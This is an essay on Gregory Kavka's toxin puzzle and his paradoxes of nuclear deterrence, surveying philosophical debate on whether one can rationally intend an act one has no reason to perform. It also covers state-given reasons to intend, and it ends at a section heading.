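# The toxin puzzle: can it be rational to intend an act you will not want to perform?

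## What is the toxin puzzle?

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action about a person who would gain a great deal by intending to do something unpleasant but nothing by doing it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) used the case to argue that people cannot form intentions at will, however large the reward. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the person can form the intention, what would prevent it, and whether a rational person would go through with the act.

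The story is far-fetched, but its structure is fairly common. Suppose your neighbour will help with your harvest this week only if he is convinced that you sincerely intend to help him next week. By next week you will already have had his help, and returning it will bring you no further benefit. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, describe the toxin puzzle as a reciprocation problem of this sort with only one person.

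### The offer

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of a woman. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day, but it would not threaten her life or have lasting effects. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will determine whether she has this intention, and she is certain that it is accurate. If the scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her bank account by ten the next morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin. He tells her that she does not have to drink it to be paid, and that she is free to change her mind once she has the money.

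In Kavka's story, the woman's husband, a biochemist, confirms what the toxin does, and her daughter, a lawyer, confirms that the billionaire has signed binding documents. She gleefully accepts, planning to take the million without drinking the toxin. Then she notices that if she still has this plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. So perhaps she will have to drink after all, which seems worth it for the money. But drinking cannot earn her the money, because by the afternoon, when she would drink, it will already be in her account or not.

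Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she commit herself to drinking the toxin. She could promise this to someone who would never release her. She could sign a contract that, if she doesn't drink, gives everything she owns, including her winnings, to the political party she likes least. Or she could hire a killer to shoot her if she doesn't drink. Any of these would probably work, so the agreement forbids them. Each would give her an independent reason to drink, and she could then intend to drink as easily as she can intend to go to the dentist.

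The agreement also forbids hiring a hypnotist to plant the intention. The puzzle is whether an ordinary person can form it "in the normal way", as Rudy-Hiller (2019) puts it in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, simply by deciding. Forgetting the main facts is forbidden too. A woman who had forgotten that the payment does not depend on drinking might well intend to drink, but only because she had lost sight of the problem. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes a subtler scheme, in which the woman arranges tonight for the toxin to be in tomorrow's tea, confident that by then she will have forgotten where it is. At midnight she can intend to drink the toxin unawares while sipping her tea, knowing that she will have no reason to drink toxin. The ban on forgetting blocks this scheme, and Mele takes the case to show that some of the difficulty comes from the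 billionaire's rules as well as from the nature of intention.

Promising herself to drink the toxin would help the agent if she took pride in never breaking promises to herself. Kavka stipulates that she is not such a person, so the agreement needs no clause against such promises. Rudy-Hiller notes that the case also excludes a masochist who enjoys suffering for its own sake. Either kind of person would gain something from the drinking itself.

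Her last hope is to find evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won if and only if they drank. She might then persuade herself that drinking is somehow necessary for the money, despite the order of events. Kavka borrows this idea from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose an act because it would be a sign of a reward already in place. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first person to receive the offer (or, in Kavka's alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers). As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin. Kavka ends the story there without saying whether she wins.

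Fear has nothing to do with her trouble. She would gladly put up with the illness if the illness bought the million.

### What it is to intend

Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, and this normally leads them to do it unless they change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future from the intention with which someone is already acting, and from simply doing something intentionally. The billionaire pays only for intention for the future, which is easy to confuse with several other states of mind.

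Intending to do something differs from wishing or wanting to do it. A man can want a cigarette more than anything else and still not have decided to light one. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, holds that even the strongest desire falls short of intention because it need not involve any commitment to act. The woman with the vial wants the money, and she wants to have the intention that would get it for her, but neither want commits her to drinking the toxin.

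Predicting that you will do something also differs from intending to do it, although the same words can express both. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction if a despairing student says it and an expression of intention if the student means to fail on purpose. Anscombe (1957) draws this contrast in the opening pages of *Intention*, but refuses to rest a theory on our intuitive grasp of it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, her own test is whether the question "Why?" applies to the statement, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The test suggests what is odd about the toxin offer. If a friend asks the woman why she is going to drink, she can't answer "for the million dollars", since drinking will not get her the money.

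Deciding is closer to intending. Clarke (2007), in *Commanding Intentions and Prize-Winning Decisions*, treats a decision as the act of forming an intention, and intending as the state that follows. Not every intention begins with a decision. People intentionally open their car doors every day without wondering whether to. The billionaire's scanner checks for the state at midnight, so the woman earns nothing if she decides at eleven to drink but abandons that decision at half past.

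### The four outcomes

Kavka doesn't assign the illness a dollar value. If the woman counts a day of it as a $10,000 loss, there are four possible results.

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She had the intention at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She did not have it | −$10,000 | $0 |

Each row shows that she is $10,000 better off not drinking tomorrow afternoon, whatever the scanner found. Each column shows that she is $1,000,000 better off having had the intention, whether or not she drinks. The intention would be worth having even if it made her certain to drink. If it leads her to drink with probability *p*, its expected value is $1,000,000 − $10,000*p*, which is at least $990,000, compared with nothing if she never forms it.

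The obvious way to reach the top right-hand cell, the outcome everybody wants, is to intend now, collect the money, and change one's mind later. The rules allow her to change her mind, but she cannot intend to drink while planning to change it. Someone who accepts a dinner invitation for Friday while planning to cancel that day does not intend to go, and a scanner that read her mind correctly would detect that. Likewise, a woman who plans at midnight not to drink the toxin does not intend at midnight to drink it. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink it. Her plan to acquire the intention defeats itself because it includes a resolve not to drink.

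Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, makes the same point by distinguishing a sequence of events from a course of action. People can sincerely intend to do something and then change their minds. This sequence of events could happen to the woman with the vial, and she would be $1,000,000 better off. But she cannot adopt it as a course of action, because she would have to intend to drink and intend not to drink at the same time.

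Van Hees and Roy give the conflict a formal shape. They draw the offer as a decision in two steps. At the first step the agent forms the intention or does not, and at the second, which she reaches only if she has formed it, she drinks or does not. (They assume that nobody offers the vial to a person without the intention, so the −$10,000 outcome drops out.) They then impose two requirements on an ideally rational agent with full information. Her plan must have the highest payoff available, and if it includes forming an intention to do something, it must also include doing that thing. There are only three plans to check:

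- Form the intention and do not drink. This has the highest payoff, $1,000,000, but breaks the consistency requirement.
- Form the intention and drink. This is consistent, but at $990,000 it is not the best available.
- Do not form the intention. This is also consistent, and it pays nothing.

No plan meets both requirements. Van Hees and Roy see this conflict as the core of the puzzle. They also prove that in any situation where forming an intention is itself a possible move with its own effects, the same conflict arises for some choice of payoffs.

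### The argument step by step

Levy gives a numbered argument, which Kavka's paper does not contain. The following version is slightly simplified and written in the voice of the person who has received the offer.

1. Whether I have won the money by tomorrow morning does not depend on what I do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So I will have no good reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
3. I will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
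4. I recognise all of this tonight.
5. I cannot intend to do what I believe I will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So I cannot form the intention tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow.
7. So I cannot win the money.

Most of the offer's rules exclude something that would undermine one of these lines. Helpful evidence from earlier recipients would cast doubt on line 1. A side bet, or pride in keeping promises to yourself, would give you a reason to drink, which line 2 denies you have. Forgetting would make line 4 false, and hypnosis would produce the intention without the deliberation that line 5 is supposed to constrain.

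With the loopholes closed, anyone who still thinks the woman can win the money has to reject something more basic, such as the step from line 1 to line 2. That step holds only if a good reason to drink must be a benefit that drinking brings about. Some philosophers deny this and think the reason can lie in the past, in the fact that the woman formed an intention to drink and was rational to form it. Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution and spends most of his paper arguing against it.

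The argument depends most on line 5. Kavka's version says that one cannot intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act", which is why the argument needs line 3 as well as line 2. Levy thinks a variant may also be acceptable, on which I cannot intend to do what I know I will not do. This variant ties intention to beliefs about one's own future conduct rather than to reasons. The two versions give the same result for an ordinary person facing the billionaire, but a philosopher can accept one and reject the other.

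Rudy-Hiller reports wide though not universal agreement that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to, and names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Kavka's own claim was a little weaker than line 6, since he wrote that a person in this position cannot form the intention "or [will] have extreme difficulty doing so" without exotic tricks.

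### Three questions that are easy to run together

The toxin puzzle raises three questions, and discussions of it go wrong when they treat them as one. Holton (2009) separates them in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes: whether one can form the intention to drink the toxin, whether it is rational to form it if one can, and whether it is rational to drink the toxin when the time comes.

An answer to one does not automatically answer the others. Levy argues that the toxin case may be an example of an intention that would be rational to have, with so much money at stake, but that nobody in the situation can form. Inferring that the intention is possible because it would be rational therefore assumes the very thing in dispute. Rudy-Hiller draws a related distinction between two kinds of constraint. A metaphysical constraint sets conditions that a state of mind must meet to count as an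 intention at all. A rational constraint limits only what a person can rationally come to intend, so she might still acquire the intention in some other way, such as through hypnosis. Line 5 of the argument must state a metaphysical constraint if line 6 is to mean that she literally cannot form the intention.

Levy's answers show that the questions are distinct. He holds that intending to drink the toxin would be rational but drinking it would be irrational, and he does not think that the irrationality of drinking by itself settles whether the intention is possible. Gauthier answers yes to all three questions.

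### Kavka's two morals

Kavka drew two conclusions from the case. The first is that intentions are only partly voluntary. If an intention were an inner performance or a command to oneself, the woman could easily earn the million by producing one at midnight. Kavka proposes instead that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, where a reason is some feature of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. He compares intentions to beliefs. Nobody can believe that it is raining merely because someone has offered a prize for believing it, since beliefs are constrained by evidence. He thinks intentions are similarly constrained by reasons for action.

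Kavka also concludes that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. (Holton suggests that the reverse could also happen, if the billionaire paid only people who drank the toxin without intending to.) We ordinarily judge an intention both by the consequences of having it and by whether the intended act makes sense, and we seldom notice that these are two standards because they usually agree. When they disagree, Kavka says, the agent must fail to be rational in some way. Her act or her intention may be irrational, or she may lose some other part of her good sense, such as her correct belief that she does not need to drink to get the money.

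Kavka had made similar points five years earlier in an article on nuclear deterrence, which involves a conditional intention to retaliate if attacked. The toxin case grew out of a conversation about that article with the philosopher Tyler Burge. Kavka took it to show that the same problem can arise when the intention is unconditional.

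## Can it be right to intend to do something wrong?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked whether it could be right to threaten something terrible and mean it. His main example is a nation that faces a hostile nuclear superpower. Its leaders believe that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, and that the threat will work only if they are sincere, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. It would also punish those who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but the leaders recognise that these gains could not justify it.

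### Special Deterrent Situations

Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that:

1. he probably cannot prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence unless he intends to harm innocent people if it occurs;
2. having this conditional intention would very likely deter the offence;
3. the harms on both sides are very large, and the harm he threatens is roughly as great as the harm of the offence, or smaller;
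4. if the offence occurred, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Suppose that an attack would cause a loss of 100 and that retaliating would add another 100. Without a threat, the chance of an attack is 50%. A sincere threat reduces it to 1%.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Sincere threat | 1% | 200 | 2 |
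| Bluff that the enemy believes | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Bluff that the enemy sees through | 50% | 100 | 50 |

The sincere threat cuts the expected loss from 50 to 2. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds harm, raising the loss from 100 to 200.

A successful bluff would be better still, so the first condition for a Special Deterrent Situation is that the enemy would probably see through one, perhaps because the defender is a bad liar or a group that has to decide things collectively. Kavka admits that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations will meet his definition.

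In his 1987 book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replaced the third condition with the requirement that the harms and their probabilities, taken together, substantially favour having the intention. With the figures above, the sincere threat would still reduce the expected loss if retaliation were 40 times as destructive as the attack, a case the original wording excludes.

A lower expected loss is not enough to make forming the intention right, since many moral theories do not judge acts by expected harm alone. Kavka therefore adds an assumption that when a very large amount of utility is at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, even if other moral considerations count against it. He restricts this assumption in three ways. The stakes must consist of harms to avoid, not just benefits to gain. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the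 agent does anything else. And the most useful act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. The last restriction is a concession to absolutists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. They can accept the assumption if they forbid only the acts themselves, not small risks of doing them or intentions to do them.

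### The Wrongful Intentions Principle

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The fourth condition implies that it would be wrong to retaliate. But the first two imply that forming the intention to retaliate is probably necessary, and very probably enough, to prevent a terrible injustice. Since forming it will very probably succeed, it carries only a small risk of mass killing. The third condition and the utilitarian assumption therefore imply that the defender should form it.

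This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He thinks philosophers consider the principle so obvious that they rarely state it, though he finds it at least implicitly in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and others. He gives three reasons for its appeal. If a man plans a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him just as bad as a murderer. If he changes his mind instead, we think he has corrected a moral fault. And we often treat an intention as the beginning of the intended act, so we give it the same moral status.

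Intending to do something wrong does not seem to become right just because the intention is conditional. Suppose a man intends to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, but the neighbour happens never to do so. Kavka thinks the man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if the neighbour had insulted him and he had killed the neighbour.

He answers that the principle makes the morality of an intention depend entirely on the intended act. This is usually reasonable, because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But intentions can also have what he calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not the agent ever does the intended act. Here the intention leads the enemy to decide not to attack, and this effect outweighs everything else. The man with the insulting neighbour, by contrast, gets no such benefit from his intention, and it is only by luck that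 he never acts on it.

### Why a good person cannot form the intention

Even if the defender ought to form the intention, she may be unable to. Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent in a Special Deterrent Situation cannot intend to retaliate. The argument has four steps:

1. She recognises that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.
2. If she does not treat these as conclusive reasons for her, she is not morally good.
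3. If she does treat them as conclusive but is still disposed to retaliate, she is irrational, because her disposition conflicts with her own view of the reasons.
4. So while she remains rational and good, she cannot have the intention. Nor can she form it, since forming it would mean having it.

She could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. Even if the pledge left her disposed to retaliate, that disposition would not be a rational intention, because it would not have come from her view of the reasons for retaliating. He grants that people can sometimes intend something for no reason without being irrational, but not when they recognise significant reasons against it. The toxin argument relies on a very similar restriction.

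He suggests that the conflict arises because a deliberately formed intention belongs to two different acts. It is the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the act intended. Normally, either both acts serve the agent's purposes or neither does. But they can differ when the agent gains from being disposed to act against their own interests. For example, a small country may deter an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal.

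A vengeful person, who would punish an attacker no matter how much this harmed others, can easily form the intention. So some people can do the right thing in this situation, but people who are both rational and good cannot. Kavka points out that this contradicts the Right-Good Principle, which holds that doing something is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. He suspects that most people regard this principle as almost true by definition.

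It is awkward to call an act right for someone who cannot do it. In the later version, Kavka says only that forming the intention would be right for such agents "if they could". A good agent who still wanted to form the intention would have to change her own values first, which leads to his third paradox, about deliberate self-corruption.

### How deterrent intentions differ from the toxin intention

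Kavka classes both deterrent intentions and the intention to drink the toxin as "problematic intentions". Carrying out such an intention has bad effects, but having it is good overall because of its autonomous effects, which don't depend on carrying it out. A deterrent intention is conditional, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never arises. In the numerical example, a defender who forms the intention has a 99% chance of never having to decide whether to retaliate. But the woman who wins the billionaire's million is certain to face the decision whether to drink the toxin the next afternoon.

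The toxin case counts against the idea that the first paradox depends on this remoteness, and that we tolerate the deterrent intention only because we expect never to see it carried out. The intention to drink the toxin is unconditional, and it is still worth having even though the act is not worth doing. Kavka used the case this way against David Gauthier, who had argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out.

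Drinking the toxin harms only the drinker, so the case raises a question about rationality but not about morality. Nuclear deterrence raises both questions, and they can have different answers. If rationality is just choosing effective means to one's ends, a leader who wanted revenge and was indifferent to foreign lives might retaliate rationally, though still immorally. Kavka says that such a leader faces a moral paradox but no paradox of rationality. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, supposes instead that the defender's ends are morally good, and so urgent that it would be immoral to pursue them irrationally. On that assumption, whatever is irrational for her is also wrong.

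### Is the intention wrong after all?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny keeps the Wrongful Intentions Principle and concludes that nuclear deterrence is wrong, because it requires a conditional intention to kill innocent people. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) rejects this argument but explains well why people find it convincing. Someone who intends an act is committed to it in the same way as someone who does it. If the intention is conditional and never leads to action, only circumstances outside the agent's full control have prevented the act. In a nuclear standoff, those circumstances are the enemy's decisions. A commander who destroyed a city and one who would have destroyed it may have been equally willing, and differ only in what their enemies chose to do.

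Kenny also denies that a very low risk of retaliation makes the intention acceptable. As Kavka reconstructs the argument, a leader who was certain that the attack would never come could not properly be said to intend to retaliate. A leader who is not certain accepts some chance of carrying out a massacre, which is wrong. Kavka replies that this assumes no risk is small enough to be acceptable. Kenny's only support for that assumption is the principle in dispute.

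Ordinary threats seem to favour Kenny. Kavka discusses an example from James Sterba, in which a gunman sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The threat will probably work without his having to shoot, but he is still wrong to form the intention. Kavka says that the example omits what matters, since the gunman is not preventing a grave injustice. If you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would no longer be clear that he was wrong.

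But the revised gunman threatens only the thief, whereas nuclear retaliation would mainly harm people who had no part in the attack. Kavka's other example, adapted from Douglas Lackey, has innocent victims, but the threatened wrong is very small. A man's family will massacre members of a persecuted minority if any member of the group approaches him. He can find no other way to keep them away, so he intends to spit in the face of any who approach. Neither example combines innocent victims with a threat of serious harm, so they give only limited support to a conclusion about nuclear weapons.

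McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks Kenny's argument is the wrong reason to oppose it. He asks whether the prohibition on intending a massacre is absolute. If it is not, sufficiently good consequences can override it, and a defender of deterrence can treat the willingness to massacre as, in Kenny's description of the view he rejects, "a slight and almost metaphysical evil". If the prohibition is absolute, running a successful deterrent is just as wrong as using the weapons. McMahan doubts that even the argument's supporters believe this. The American Catholic bishops, for instance, held that it is wrong to intend to kill the innocent as part of a deterrent strategy, but they gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" that they would not have given to burning cities.

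A good reply to the second half of this dilemma is that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally wrong, as Dworkin (1985) argues in *Nuclear Intentions*. Firing a pistol at a baby is impermissible whether the pistol holds five bullets or six, but someone forced to choose should choose five. An opponent of deterrence can therefore say that the threat is impermissible and that using the weapons would be much worse. But the opponent must still explain why a leader should avoid the lesser wrong when, as in the example above, avoiding it makes a nuclear attack fifty times as likely.

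### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis accepts the first paradox, that it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to retaliate. He sees no contradiction, because forming the intention and carrying it out are separate acts, done at different times, and one can be right while the other is wrong. He says the case is sad because forming the intention, which one should do, might cause one to retaliate, which one should not do.

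This might seem too quick, since a single person performs both acts. Lewis imagines that the crews in the missile fields and submarines really do practise paradoxical deterrence. By forming the intention to retaliate, they protected their country in the best way possible. But they are now ready to kill vast numbers of people purely for vengeance, and most of the victims would be powerless subjects of the enemy government. Lewis says that each crew member does right by forming the intention and would do wrong by retaliating. He thinks nobody needs a single overall verdict on whether they are good or evil, except a God who has to send the whole man to Heaven or Hell.

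Lewis also considers an objection that bears directly on the toxin puzzle. An intention seems to combine beliefs and desires about one's own future conduct, so to implant the intention to retaliate, you would have to implant a desire that retaliating would satisfy. But then it would be rational to retaliate after all. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because retaliating would satisfy the implanted desire without serving your desires taken as a whole.

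Kavka reached a similar conclusion in 1987. He proposed that the Wrongful Intentions Principle should not apply to problematic intentions. He agreed with Kenny's side that there is something wrong with the intention itself and with the character of anyone who has it, but denied that it is therefore wrong to form it. To allow for this, he had changed the wording of the principle from "intending" to do wrong in 1978 to "forming the intention" in 1987.

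Pustoszkin, in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, published in the Polish ethics journal *Etyka*, tries to keep the principle and all four conditions. She proposes that an intention has the same moral status as the intended act. On this view, the intention to deter an attack is good because deterring one is good, while the intention to retaliate is wrong because retaliating is wrong. She argues that a rational and moral leader can intend to deter without intending to retaliate. The leader might bluff, or might intend to acquire the intention to retaliate while remaining undecided about whether to retaliate.

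In a Special Deterrent Situation, neither of these is likely to work, because under the first condition the defender probably must actually intend to retaliate. A leader who only intends to form that intention is like the woman who plans to collect the million and leave the vial alone. The billionaire would not pay her, and good enough spies would tell the enemy that the leader had not made up her mind.

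A more radical proposal, which Pustoszkin attributes to Daniel Farrell, is that forming an intention can be neither right nor wrong. On this view, forming an intention is more like coming to believe something than like choosing to act. The toxin puzzle lends this some support, since the woman cannot simply choose to have the intention that would make her rich. But people can take steps to acquire an intention, and those steps are ordinary acts that can be right or wrong.

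### Intentions or risks?

McMahan thinks the problem with nuclear deterrence is the risk that someone will use the weapons. He imagines two countries that face the same kind of enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have moral scruples and have deliberately left the question undecided, though they might well retaliate under pressure. Incertia's enemy senses this hesitation and is more likely to attack. Suppose that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia then has a 5% chance of using its weapons, compared with 1% for Sinceria. Yet Kenny's argument counts only against Sinceria, which McMahan finds absurd.

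In his other example, the only person who can release nuclear weapons is a leader who would never use them. She can prevent an attack by bluffing, but her officers must believe the threat is real, so they will intend to fire if she gives the order. If any policy that requires such an intention is wrong, she must not bluff, even though the weapons will never be used and the bluff would probably save millions of people. McMahan instead proposes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing wrong or to support a policy that carries such a risk. He does not treat this principle as absolute, so a large enough difference in consequences could override it. His position is therefore closer to Kavka's than his opposition to deterrence suggests, since in a Special Deterrent Situation the risk is small and the benefit very large.

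Dworkin defends the moral importance of intentions against this. In the bluffing case, he says, the officers intend only to obey orders, and the leader's unwillingness to harm the innocent is what matters about her. He then compares two imaginary defence systems, each of which turns back half of all incoming missiles. An "autoretaliator" sends them to enemy cities, which its owners have chosen as targets in order to deter an attack. A "bounce-back" system returns each missile to its launch site, and many of these sites are near cities. Dworkin thinks that only bounce-back is permissible, even if the two systems put civilians at exactly the same risk.

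His reason is that the owners of the autoretaliator need the civilians to be in danger. If the enemy moved people out of the cities, the owners would have to aim at wherever those people had gone, or the threat would lose its force. The owners of the bounce-back system foresee the danger to civilians but do not use it, so they would have no reason to change anything if the enemy moved its missiles into the desert.

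Kavka accepts that this shows a difference in the owners' values but denies that it shows a difference in what they may do. He says that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure passers-by. This reply is weak because you do not need the passers-by to be there, so throwing the dynamite resembles bounce-back rather than the autoretaliator, which the question was about.

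Dworkin also argues that one must be able to justify a threat to the people it endangers. An aggressor cannot reasonably complain about a threat of force in self-defence, but Soviet civilians could complain, since American disarmament would have freed them from any risk of American missiles. Kavka has a better answer to this argument. He objects that it demands too much, since we think a quarantine can be justified even if the people it confines do not benefit on the whole.

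### Does real deterrence fit the paradox?

Lewis accepts the paradox but thinks it has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that countries actually practise. His title refers to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to become both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thinks a Christian should refuse to draw any conclusion from the case, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He argues that the story of paradoxical nuclear deterrence is just as impossible, because nobody could know that retaliation would achieve nothing.

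After a large attack, a commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would not know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war. A counterattack might be useless slaughter or the only way to save the country. Lewis thinks it could well be right to launch one, as the best gamble available.

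Commanders can therefore intend to retaliate only to the extent that it would be right. Lewis hopes and believes that American commanders intend no more than this, and he warns against inferring anything worse from the military's plans for massive attacks. He thinks the limited intention is frightening enough to deter an enemy, because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and a far smaller arsenal was enough to deter Stalin. If some commanders intend useless vengeance, they are creating a needless danger and were wrong to form the intention. Either way, nobody has rightly formed an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

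Kavka is less confident that deterrence is so easy. He wants it to work even against reckless future leaders in a desperate crisis, and it might take years to recognise such a leader, as it did with Hitler. He also doubts that a country can avoid an immoral intention just because its leaders put off deciding. On his account, a nation intends to do something if it has the means and plans to use them, and would probably carry the plans out, so it could intend to retaliate immorally even if none of its leaders had decided to. He concludes that we do not know whether the paradox applies to nuclear deterrence. Nye (2023) returned to the subject in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, almost four decades after his book on it, and found the basic dilemma unchanged. Deterrence requires some prospect that a country will use its weapons, but making them easy to use could have highly immoral consequences.

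## Is a reward for intending a reason to intend?

Kavka thought that the million-dollar prize gave the woman with the vial a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Many philosophers agree that the intention would make her rich but deny that this is a reason to intend to drink, or at least a reason of the right kind. Their view might explain why she cannot win the prize.

### Object-given and state-given reasons

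Derek Parfit called the two kinds of reason at issue object-given and state-given, terms he introduced for desires. An object-given reason to want something comes from facts about the thing wanted, and a state-given reason comes from facts about having the desire. Hieronymi gives an example in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005). If your team must win tonight to reach the championships, you have an object-given reason to want to win. If your teammates would be offended to learn that you didn't care, you have a state-given reason to want to win.

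An object-given reason to intend an act is a reason to do it. A state-given reason comes from the benefit of having the intention. The woman has a state-given reason to intend to drink, worth $1,000,000. Her only object-given reason counts against drinking, because the toxin would make her ill, which she considers as bad as losing $10,000.

Beliefs show the same contrast. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, compares two attempts to persuade people to believe in God. Anselm tried to prove that God exists, while Pascal argued that believing was the better bet. Someone convinced by Anselm's proof can simply believe, but someone who accepts Pascal's argument still has work to do, perhaps by taking the Eucharist more often and discussing theology less with atheist friends. Pascal's argument also doesn't make the belief any more reasonable as a belief, because it offers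 no evidence that God exists. *Reasons to Intend* gives the example of believing that Trump is a good president. This belief might improve your chances of an attractive job offer, but you can't simply adopt it for that reason.

Schroeder finds both features in the toxin case. It is harder to form an intention for a reward that depends on the intention than for one that depends on the act, and the reward for intending does not seem to make the intention more rational. Philosophers therefore now describe the bribe to believe and the prize for intending as reasons of "the wrong kind".

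Schroeder discusses the rule that something is the right kind of reason for or against intending an act if and only if it is a reason for or against doing it. By this rule, the million is the wrong kind of reason. The rule is more exact than saying that the right kind of reason for an attitude is one that bears on its object, which Schroeder points out is too loose. On a common view, believing that you will go to the beach and intending to go have the same object, the proposition that you go to the beach. Evidence that you will go bears on that proposition, but it is not a reason to intend to go.

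### The sceptical view

Some philosophers go further and say that the million is no reason at all to intend to drink. On this view, often associated with Parfit, it is only a reason to want the intention or to try to bring it about. Persson defends a view of this sort in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, arguing that everyday language can mislead us because what we call a reason for an attitude is sometimes only a reason to want the attitude or to try to acquire it. This fits the story well. Because of the money, the woman wants the intention and goes round her family looking for ways to acquire it, which is perfectly rational but does not amount to intending to drink.

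Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, sets out an argument that he thinks lies behind many people's unease about such reasons:

1. If something is a reason for you to intend an act, it could be the reason for which you intend it.
2. If something is not a reason for you to do the act, it could not be the reason for which you intend it.
3. So if something is not a reason for you to do the act, it is not a reason for you to intend it.

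Morauta rejects the argument. The second premise is false as it stands, because people can be mistaken about what is a reason for an act. Erica wrongly believes that its being Tuesday is a reason to drink the beer in front of her, and she can intend to drink the beer because it is Tuesday. But a sceptic can restrict the premise to things that the agent believes are not reasons for the act. The woman with the vial knows that the million is not a reason to drink, so she does not make Erica's mistake.

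Morauta also doubts the first premise, using the example of Mary, an obsessive killjoy who cannot do anything she believes would be fun. Mary would have fun at tonight's concert, which seems to be a reason for her to go, even though she could never go for that reason. If so, the money may be a reason for the woman to intend to drink, even though she cannot form the intention for that reason. The comparison is limited, though, because Mary's problem is a quirk of her psychology, whereas the woman's seems to be one that almost anybody would have in her place.

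### Settling whether to drink

Hieronymi agrees with the sceptics about which reasons are proper, but she thinks they have not explained why. Philosophers often define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. The million clearly meets that definition, since it counts heavily in favour of intending to drink. The sceptic also cannot say that benefits are never proper reasons for states of mind, because if supposing something would advance an argument, that is a good reason to suppose it.

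She proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. We form some attitudes just by settling a question. If you settle whether the butler is guilty, you thereby believe that he is or that he isn't. If you settle whether to go for a swim, you thereby intend to go or not to go. The right kind of reason for such an attitude is one you take to bear on the question you settle in forming it.

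Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler did it, and you are a terrible liar. You may be completely convinced that it would be good to believe in his guilt. But the usefulness of the belief doesn't settle whether he did it, so you still don't believe that he did.

The woman is in the same position. Because of the million, she concludes immediately that it would be good to intend to drink the toxin. She now has a belief about an intention, and perhaps a further intention to acquire it. But she still has to decide whether to drink, and the million doesn't help her with that, because drinking will not affect whether she gets it. Trying harder to form the intention is useless for a similar reason, since more effort gives her nothing that bears on whether to drink.

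Hieronymi accepts that the usefulness of an intention can bear on whether to act. If you complain that I have no intention of coming to your party, your complaint can be a reason for me to come. Or suppose that a researcher with an intention detector asks you to intend to drink a glass of water. You can simply drink it, knowing that deciding to drink will produce the intention the researcher wants to observe. According to Hieronymi, the toxin case differs in its timing. The intention is useful to the woman at midnight, but by the afternoon she will have no further use for it, and she knows this when she is trying to form it.

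### Reasons for making up your mind

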